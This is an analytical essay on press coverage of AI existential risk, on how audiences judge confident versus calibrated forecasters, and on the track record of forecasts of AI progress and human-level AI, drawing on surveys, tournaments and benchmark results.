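OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles about AI from the six months before and after on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, just over sixfold, although their abstract says tenfold. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller.

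In sentences about AI, warnings became about three times as common relative to everything else. The number of such sentences also rose about sevenfold, so the sites published roughly twenty times as many warnings as before. Quoted statements and references to leaders also became more common.

Most of this alarm had little to do with superintelligence. Two people read 400 sentences that contained language about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences before ChatGPT and about two-thirds afterwards. Many of the new sentences were about fraud, abuse or cheating in exams. Vague threats from AI rose from around 15% of the sentences to around 29%, and some of these may have been about machines far beyond human ability.

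Newspapers may also have been more critical than their reputation suggests. A study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found fascination with ChatGPT but also more nuanced and critical reporting than people had assumed. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that coverage in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal focused most often on effects on society and the economy.

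### Differences between countries and political leanings

The best measure of how often the press covers existential risk from AI comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to find and classify the harms they described. Of the 16,312 articles that described a harm, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, while about half mentioned harms to society such as job losses and political deception. The articles mentioning existential risk made up 2.8% of all those collected (7.24% × 16,312 ÷ 42,853).

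Among articles that described a harm, the share mentioning existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Right-wing outlets mentioned it more often than left-wing ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). These differences are small, and when the researchers checked 1,060 harms by hand, they found that the model had put about 15% in a clearly wrong category.

The same team looked more closely at 69 American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). When right-wing outlets discussed the safety of AI systems, they focused on loss of control, mass harm and extinction. Left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose safeguards users can easily break. Two Americans who have read a lot about "AI safety" may therefore have read about different subjects. In Britain in 2018, right-wing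 outlets had focused on economics and geopolitics, and left-wing outlets on discrimination and privacy.

Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, compared 836 English and 826 Spanish-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and found that stories about AI as a rival or threat to humanity were about equally common in both languages. Stories about investment and competition between companies were common in English but had no direct equivalent in Spanish. They also report that technology leaders often shaped the stories about extinction. Readers who distrust those leaders would then have heard the warning mostly from people they were inclined to doubt.

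### Three forecasts in the press

In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Newspapers presented this median as a shared opinion. They also left out that the question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. Their headlines featured the extinction risk rather than the survey's dates for human-level AI, which are closer to a forecast of superintelligence.

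Scientific American soon covered the survey's critics too, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, had declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to suppose that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. The extinction question, as the magazine describes it, doesn't include that assumption, so this objection applies better to other parts of the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk from AI.

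Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers share the concern, and that she had written at length about the arguments against it. The critics gave good reasons to doubt that the answers came from careful analysis. But the word "exaggerates" in the magazine's headline implies that the real risk is lower, and none of the critics offered a better estimate. The headline therefore went further than its evidence, as the headlines about 5% had.

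Coverage of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published on 30 May 2023, depended even more on the speakers. The statement was one sentence long, so reporters had little to write about except who had signed it. The New York Times headline credited the warning to "industry leaders", while the BBC's credited it to "experts". Each was accurate, since company heads and academics had both signed. A reader who distrusts companies might take the first headline as marketing and the second as science.

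The statement can't explain the rise in warnings that Ryazanov and colleagues measured, because their data ended the day after it was published. Their data does cover an open letter from that March, which called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. Paganoni and Becerra suggest that the letter served the companies' interest in regulating themselves, although a real pause would also have delayed their products.

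*AI 2027* had several features that reporters look for. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, it told a story, and its title contained a year. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo, and in May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the forecast. A politician's interest gives other journalists another reason to write about a forecast, whether or not it is accurate.

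Some newspapers later confused the year in the title with the authors' median estimate, but they did return to an old forecast. Gebru has complained that journalists rarely do this.

### Does the press inflate dramatic forecasts or dismiss them?

Some critics say that journalists give dramatic forecasts far too much attention and distract the public from present harms. People who worry about superintelligence often complain instead that journalists spent years treating it as science fiction. Nielsen partly supports both complaints. He shares the concern that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination and environmental damage, but also says that AI coverage overall has been mostly positive and led by industry.

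Surveys of researchers can't show whether 2.8% of AI articles is too many or too few, because a share of articles isn't the same kind of quantity as a share of people. The figure is close to the 3% of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which would suggest that the press gets the balance about right. It is far below the 40% of researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey who saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would suggest neglect. The count also gives a front-page story and a passing mention the same weight.

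To settle the dispute, researchers would need a list of forecasts that includes those no newspaper reported. They could collect every dated forecast of human-level AI or superintelligence from papers, surveys and public statements since, say, 2010, and record how prominent each forecaster was beforehand. Then they could count the articles about each forecast and note whether the journalist accepted, rebutted or mocked it.

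Suppose that among equally prominent forecasters, newspapers reported 30 of 100 forecasts of superintelligence within ten years and 10 of 100 more distant ones. That would support the charge that newspapers inflate dramatic forecasts. If most of the 30 articles mocked the forecast, both this charge and the charge that newspapers dismiss such forecasts would be partly right, because readers would have heard the dramatic view often but seldom heard it taken seriously. Researchers should also compare coverage before and after ChatGPT's release, since journalists could have moved from dismissing such forecasts to inflating them.

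### Coverage and belief

Coverage has clearly favoured some speakers over others, but there is much less evidence that this changed what people believe about superintelligence. In the months after ChatGPT's release, for example, newspapers published far more about AI, but people were also trying the chatbot themselves, so any rise in their expectations could have come from either the articles or their own experience. Readers can also influence coverage, because reporters with traffic targets write more about whatever already interests or frightens their audience.

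The Politico poll of September 2026 found that Harris's voters were more worried about extinction than Trump's, even though right-wing outlets mentioned it more often. This is only weak evidence that people don't simply absorb what their preferred outlets cover, since the articles were from 2022 to 2024 and many voters read no partisan news. Still, people may reject a warning they often read, or pay more attention to what their party's leader says about it.

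The experiments on articles and videos showed that seeing an item can change people's answers. They couldn't show what happens when someone reads about AI for months without encountering a particular kind of forecaster. To test that, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to newsletters that cover the same events but quote either mostly executives or mostly academics. After six months, they would ask the volunteers how likely superintelligence is by a given year and what share of AI researchers expect it by then. If only the second answer differed between the groups, the newsletters would have changed readers' beliefs about expert opinion but not their own forecasts.

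## How people judge a forecaster

Newspaper readers can rarely check a superintelligence forecast, but they can notice things about the forecaster besides his name and job. These include how sure he sounds, whether he gives one date or a range, and whether he is famous for a forecast that came true when few others expected it to. Readers may also be able to find out whether he had good reason to sound sure in the past. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such cues, but they used share prices, car accidents and other subjects far from AI, so people may respond differently to forecasts of superintelligence.

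### Confidence

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser had estimated how likely several stocks were to rise. One was fairly well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the stocks he gave a 70% chance did rise. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. In the second and third, an adviser's confidence also affected how much the students thought he knew.

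MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney think that when people have no other information about an adviser, they assume that people who know more usually sound more confident. If that is true, it makes sense to prefer the more confident adviser. But anyone can sound confident, and someone who sells advice has a good reason to.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation left little room for doubt. The arrival of superintelligence is highly uncertain, so reflective people might distrust a forecaster who claims to know the year, though Palmeira and Heath studied advice in general.

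### Ranges and probabilities

Forecasters can admit uncertainty without losing credibility. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event, forecast it themselves and, in most of the studies, rated the advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. In the two studies where they chose between an adviser who gave uncertain advice and one who gave certain advice, they more often chose the uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

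Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true figure with a stated probability. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser included an interval, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The wording of a doubt may matter too. In an experiment on decisions, Lohre (2020) found that people who said they themselves were unsure could seem less competent than people who said the situation was uncertain. A forecaster might therefore seem more competent saying "nobody can know this yet, and I put it at 25%" than "I don't really know, maybe 25%".

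These results may be compatible with the students' preference for the overconfident adviser. Both financial advisers gave likelihoods, but one gave more extreme ones. People could welcome a number and still be more impressed by 90% than by 60%.

### Calibration

Sounding sure is risky for anyone whose mistakes come to light. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) describes two experiments on how an error affects a witness's credibility. In one, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. As The Psychologist reports, people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the hesitant witness more credible.

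MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney got a similar result in two further experiments with witnesses to a car accident. People believed witnesses who had been sure when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. Neither a witness's confidence nor her accuracy alone could explain whom people believed.

A forecaster's calibration is harder to judge than a witness's. A witness either remembers what he did on a particular morning or doesn't, but a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance may have judged the odds correctly even if it doesn't happen. To check his calibration, his audience would need to compare the percentages with the outcomes for a few dozen of his forecasts. He can also excuse a miss in ways a witness can't, by saying that the event almost happened or that it would have happened if companies had not slowed down.

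### One striking success

People often admire a forecaster for predicting something hardly anyone else expected. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement, because reckless forecasters make extreme predictions much more often.

Suppose 80 of 100 economic forecasters are careful and 20 are reckless. One year inflation soars. Only 5% of the careful forecasters had predicted it, but half of the reckless ones had, because they predict something dramatic every other year.

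| | Forecasters | Predicted the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 4 |
| Reckless | 20 | 10 |

Reckless forecasters make up a fifth of the profession, but they were 10 of the 14 forecasters (71%) who predicted the rise. So an investor who hires one of the 14 will probably get bad advice for years.

Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professionals' forecasts of interest rates and inflation collected by the Wall Street Journal. The analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events, with six, was the least accurate overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the last period of the data. He had expected high inflation partly because a Californian manufacturer could not keep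 up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

These figures measure how accurate such forecasters are, not how much people admire them. In another experiment, which tested the audience more directly, 105 Californian students read about two people who predicted the height of the next person to enter a room. One said under 6 feet 8 inches and the other said over, and the person was 6 feet 7. Of the students who did not have to explain their choice, 56% thought the one who had said "over" was the better predictor, although she was wrong. When the dividing line was 5 feet 8 and the person was 5 feet 7, few students chose the wrong predictor.

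The students' choice is more reasonable than it looks. Hardly anyone is 6 feet 7, so the person who said "over" apparently knew that someone very tall was coming, while "under" would have been a safe guess about almost anybody. The students seem to have given credit for a bold prediction that was nearly right. That tendency would help forecasters who name an early date for superintelligence and miss by a year or two.

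### Fame and accuracy in politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from political experts over about twenty years, beginning in the mid-1980s. For a typical question, such as whether a government would lose power, keep it or grow stronger, participants divided ten points among the three outcomes, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened only about 70% of the time.

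Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, reports that more famous experts made less accurate forecasts, while having a doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made little difference. The finding about classified information weakens the case for trusting company heads on the grounds that they have seen unreleased systems. But an unreleased system that already works is probably more useful for forecasting next year's AI than a secret report is for forecasting a political event such as a coup.

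Tetlock largely blamed the famous experts' style of reasoning. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and often qualify what they say. Hedgehogs keep adding reasons why they are right and seldom consider why they might be wrong, so they become overconfident. The same habit makes them appealing television guests. In Tetlock's example, most producers would rather invite a guest who expects fundamentalists to overthrow the Saudi monarchy than one who thinks the monarchy is vulnerable but will probably survive.

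Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports that pundits who made dramatic forecasts between 1985 and 2005 did badly. Optimists gave an average probability of 65% to very good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to very bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

The link between thinking style and fame was modest, however. In *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005), the correlation between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight is 0.28. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 59% of the less balanced half of experts would be in the more famous half, compared with 41% of the more balanced half. Tetlock also notes that overconfident people both attract reporters and seek them out.

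In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out questions experts would have found too easy. The results therefore show that experts are overconfident about disputed questions, but experts may be reliable on settled ones. His objection doesn't help anyone who forecasts superintelligence, since few questions are more disputed.

### From politics to AI

Tetlock's results about famous experts may not apply to AI. His famous experts were people the media wanted as commentators, but Geoffrey Hinton is famous mainly for his research on neural networks. Reporters would want to interview him even if he spoke cautiously.

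Foxes also did well in politics partly because they expected things to stay much as they were. In AI, it's unclear what staying the same means. Early in 2025, a forecaster could have assumed that the best systems would keep completing tasks of about an hour, or that the length of the tasks they could complete would keep doubling. The second assumption turned out to be much more accurate, although a hedgehog with one big idea about scaling would have chosen it.

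Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs on average, but that may not hold for superintelligence, which would be a single extraordinary event. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years. They also made many spectacular mistakes, and nobody could have known in advance which predictions would prove right. No one can yet compare hedgehogs with foxes on this question because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

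Researchers seem not to have tested how people rate confident and cautious forecasters of superintelligence. Menon and Zhang varied the date in a forecast about jobs, but not how certain the experts were. The survey at Harvard in March 2026 measured the audience's confidence in their own estimates of the risk, not the speaker's confidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who raised their estimates also tended to become surer of them. The title of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is very confident, but there was no hesitant speaker to compare him with.

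### Ruth and Tomas

Suppose two equally qualified researchers forecast when superintelligence will arrive. Ruth says it will arrive by 2030. Tomas gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. If people respond as they did in the experiments on other subjects, which researcher they believe will depend on what they notice.

| What listeners notice | Subject of the experiments | Whom they would believe |
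|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Share prices | Ruth, although reflective listeners may prefer Tomas |
| A stated probability | Various uncertain events | Tomas, unless he sounds unsure of himself |
| Calibration | Witnesses to a car accident | Whoever's earlier confidence proved justified |
| A bold forecast that came true or nearly did | People's heights and earthquakes | Ruth, if she has made one |

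When listeners have no track record to check, Ruth probably has the advantage. Tomas's 50% may sound noncommittal to many people, and a producer would rather invite Ruth. But the two also disagree about the future, since Tomas thinks superintelligence will probably not exist by 2030. A listener who finds 2030 absurd will prefer him however he phrases his forecast. To test the effect of confidence alone, an experimenter would have to compare "95% by 2030" with "60% by 2030".

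Now suppose listeners can look up ten earlier forecasts that each of them made about AI. Six of each person's forecasts came true, but Ruth had stated all ten of hers as certain, while Tomas had given each of his a 60% chance. Listeners who only count successes will rate the two equally, but those who also look at the stated confidence will see that Tomas judged his own knowledge accurately and Ruth was overconfident. The witness experiments suggest that most people who saw this would switch to Tomas.

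Even this record may be weaker evidence than it seems. If all ten forecasts were about how soon AI would pass some test, they may all have depended on one guess about the speed of progress, so ten successes would be little better evidence than one. And if newspapers mention only Ruth's most surprising success, such as an early forecast that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2025, readers won't learn about her four failures.

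In 2031, listeners will be able to judge the forecasts by what happened. Ruth's can be treated as a 95% chance. If superintelligence has arrived by the end of 2030, she gave that outcome 3.8 times as much probability as Tomas did (95 ÷ 25). If it hasn't, he gave that outcome 15 times as much as she did (75 ÷ 5). A miss should therefore damage her reputation more than a success improves it. Tetlock found that the media do roughly the opposite with political experts, giving them a great deal of attention for bold claims and rarely holding their mistakes against them.

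An arrival in 2031 would be the hardest case for listeners. Ruth would have missed her deadline, and Tomas would have been right that 2030 was too soon. Yet many people would probably say that Ruth had seen it coming, as the students did with the predictor who said "over 6 feet 8". They might have a point. Tomas had spread 25 percentage points over the ten years from 2031 to 2040, or about 2.5 per year. If Ruth had put most of her remaining 5 points on 2031, she gave that year a higher probability than he did.

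## How accurate forecasts of AI have been, by type of forecaster

AI experts have predicted recent progress more accurately than superforecasters have, but both groups underestimated it. Many early AI researchers expected too much and named dates that passed long ago, and *AI 2027* predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred. No one's forecasts of superintelligence itself have been tested yet, so anyone using these records has to reason from nearer events, such as AI systems' scores on standard tests (benchmarks).

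### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

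Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by overstating or understating their confidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.22 if she says 60%, and 0.25 if she says 90%.

Because the difference between 0.21 and 0.22 is so small, we also can't learn much from short records. Suppose many unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. They would need to answer about 340 questions before the first forecaster's expected lead was twice as large as its random error. If the second forecaster always said 30%, about 21 questions would be enough.

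*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives scores for ten expert forecasters hired by the forecasting website Metaculus. Their scores ranged from about 0.005 in one subject to 0.16 in another. Some subjects had fewer than 20 questions, so much of that range could be luck.

We can't score a forecast of superintelligence by 2040 until superintelligence arrives or 2040 passes. We can already score some older forecasts, such as I. J. Good's view that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He gave it more than 50%, so his Brier score is worse than 0.25. But we still can't score a contemporary who expected such a machine in 2100. Until superintelligence arrives, the only forecasts we can show to be wrong are those that were too early. There would therefore be a long list of failed dates even if most forecasters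 expected superintelligence later than it will come.

To judge forecasters sooner, we have to assume that people who are good at predicting the next three years are also good at predicting the next twenty, and that the nearer events are steps towards superintelligence. The second assumption is disputed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure progress towards it. Two forecasters could therefore predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about human-level AI. Epoch AI gives this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who estimated that automating remote jobs would take 40 years.

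### Published predictions since the 1950s

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Predictions were often fifty years apart. Experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of their 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to a prediction of AI's arrival.

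Armstrong and Sotala (2012) misread their own spreadsheet when they compared predictions by experts and non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on unexplained expert judgement, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), writing under the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

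AI Impacts (2015), Grace's organisation, published medians from a cleaned version of the data, and Armstrong later compared the predictions by field. The two analyses use slightly different selections of predictions.

| Group | People giving dates since 2000 | Their median date | Share of predictions 10–25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% |
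| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% |

The groups' forecasts differed, although the samples are tiny. This doesn't show which group is more accurate, because all four median dates are still in the future.

The seven AI researchers in the data who made predictions before 2000 gave a median date of 1988, and their dates have passed. But people who publish predictions are not typical of their field. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. In the 1970s, most computer scientists who answered a survey apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. The field's reputation for wild optimism may come in large part from the minority who made their predictions public.

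Two analyses found little evidence for the popular explanation that people predict early dates because they hope AI will arrive in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala looked at 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, and only 12 gave a date within five years of the person's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how many years away they thought AI was. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, 30-year-olds would on average put it about 40 years further away than 70-year-olds.

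Armstrong and Sotala attributed poor predictions to slow feedback. Experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out. Forecasting tournaments partly solve this problem by including questions with short deadlines.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity, had 169 participants and 172 questions. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group gave to the AI progress that occurred.

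| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. For the other three tests, participants predicted how high AI would score. Over many such questions, well-calibrated forecasters would see results above and below their expectations about equally often, and the chances they gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred would average about 50%. The experts' average was about 25%, and the superforecasters' was about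 10%.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, partly because superforecasters' forecasts were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

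The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect the optimism of people who work on a technology more than special insight into it. To pick the more accurate group for each field in 2022, a reader would have needed to know already that AI would advance quickly and carbon capture would stall.

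Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters in both groups. The Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend. Armstrong and two colleagues had also found models superior to expert judgement when they examined five famous cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

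Superforecasters sometimes expect more from AI than experts and the public do, including at forecasting, the subject they know best. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* concerns a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

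The Institute's newer expert panel has made a similar error to the tournament's participants. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts how well AI would do by 2030 on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert said 75%, and the median member of the public said 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. Less than a year after the panel's results came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Institute has since acknowledged, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

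The panel's best-known answer, the 23% for "rapid progress" by 2030, will be harder to score because, as critics pointed out, it was a guess at the share of panellists who would choose that scenario. If 60% of panellists choose it in 2030, the average expert will have guessed 37 points too low. Nobody will be able to calculate the experts' Brier score for rapid progress itself, because they never gave a probability for it.

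### People who expect fast progress

Superforecasters and academic experts tend to doubt that superintelligence is close. People who think it might be close have made detailed short-term forecasts too. In late 2024 and early 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

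| Question | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
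| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts are impressive, especially for FrontierMath, although some participants had an advantage. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Participants badly underestimated revenue, partly because the organisers had given them an old figure for OpenAI. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, a typical growth assumption would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion.

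They did less well on three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% each time.

*AI 2027* overestimated AI progress in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that AI advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast (about $20 billion, against $18 billion), but AI sped up programmers' work less than predicted. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%, by the AI Futures Project's count.

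The authors got the 65% by averaging predictions within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then combining the categories. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of what AI can do. The 65% also depends on whether reality is compared with their model or with the graph they published, which contained an error. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

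Other graders have judged the SWE-bench forecast less harshly. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls it "remarkably close" because one model reached 82% by the end of September 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct answers. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that solved every fair problem might have scored only about 84%. Forecasters who seemed overconfident about AI may therefore have been wrong partly because they trusted the test too much.

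In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. The higher estimate does not necessarily mean AI sped up, because they had also stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench forecast. They admitted two other misses: as far as they knew, the Chinese government had not merged its AI companies' projects, and their chosen survey showed no rise in how important Americans considered AI.

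A scenario is bound to get some details wrong. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that a specific story can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. *AI 2027* deserves credit for making predictions that people could check. However, its authors chose the measures and graded the results themselves, and a stricter or more generous grader could have reached a noticeably different figure.

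*AI 2027* owes some of its reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, published in 2021. Scott Alexander claims on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that someone who missed the date could have mistaken the earlier forecast for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and readers remember Kokotajlo's essay because it turned out well.

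Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by about 2027, has also done fairly well so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade in importance, and the three on track could still fail.

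Company heads have made some of the boldest forecasts, but nobody seems to have scored them systematically. By April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Most of that period is still ahead, and a sympathetic grader could probably find a definition of AGI that an existing system meets.

### How the dates have moved

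Forecast dates for human-level AI have generally moved earlier. The dates below are medians. Each row uses its own definition of human-level AI, so dates can be compared only within a row.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
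| Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programming tools | Late 2029 (around January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | A superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

The researchers' estimates come from two AI Impacts surveys, as Sarma and colleagues report. The second survey was in 2023, so these dates do not reflect the past three years of progress. Kokotajlo's programming dates appear in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

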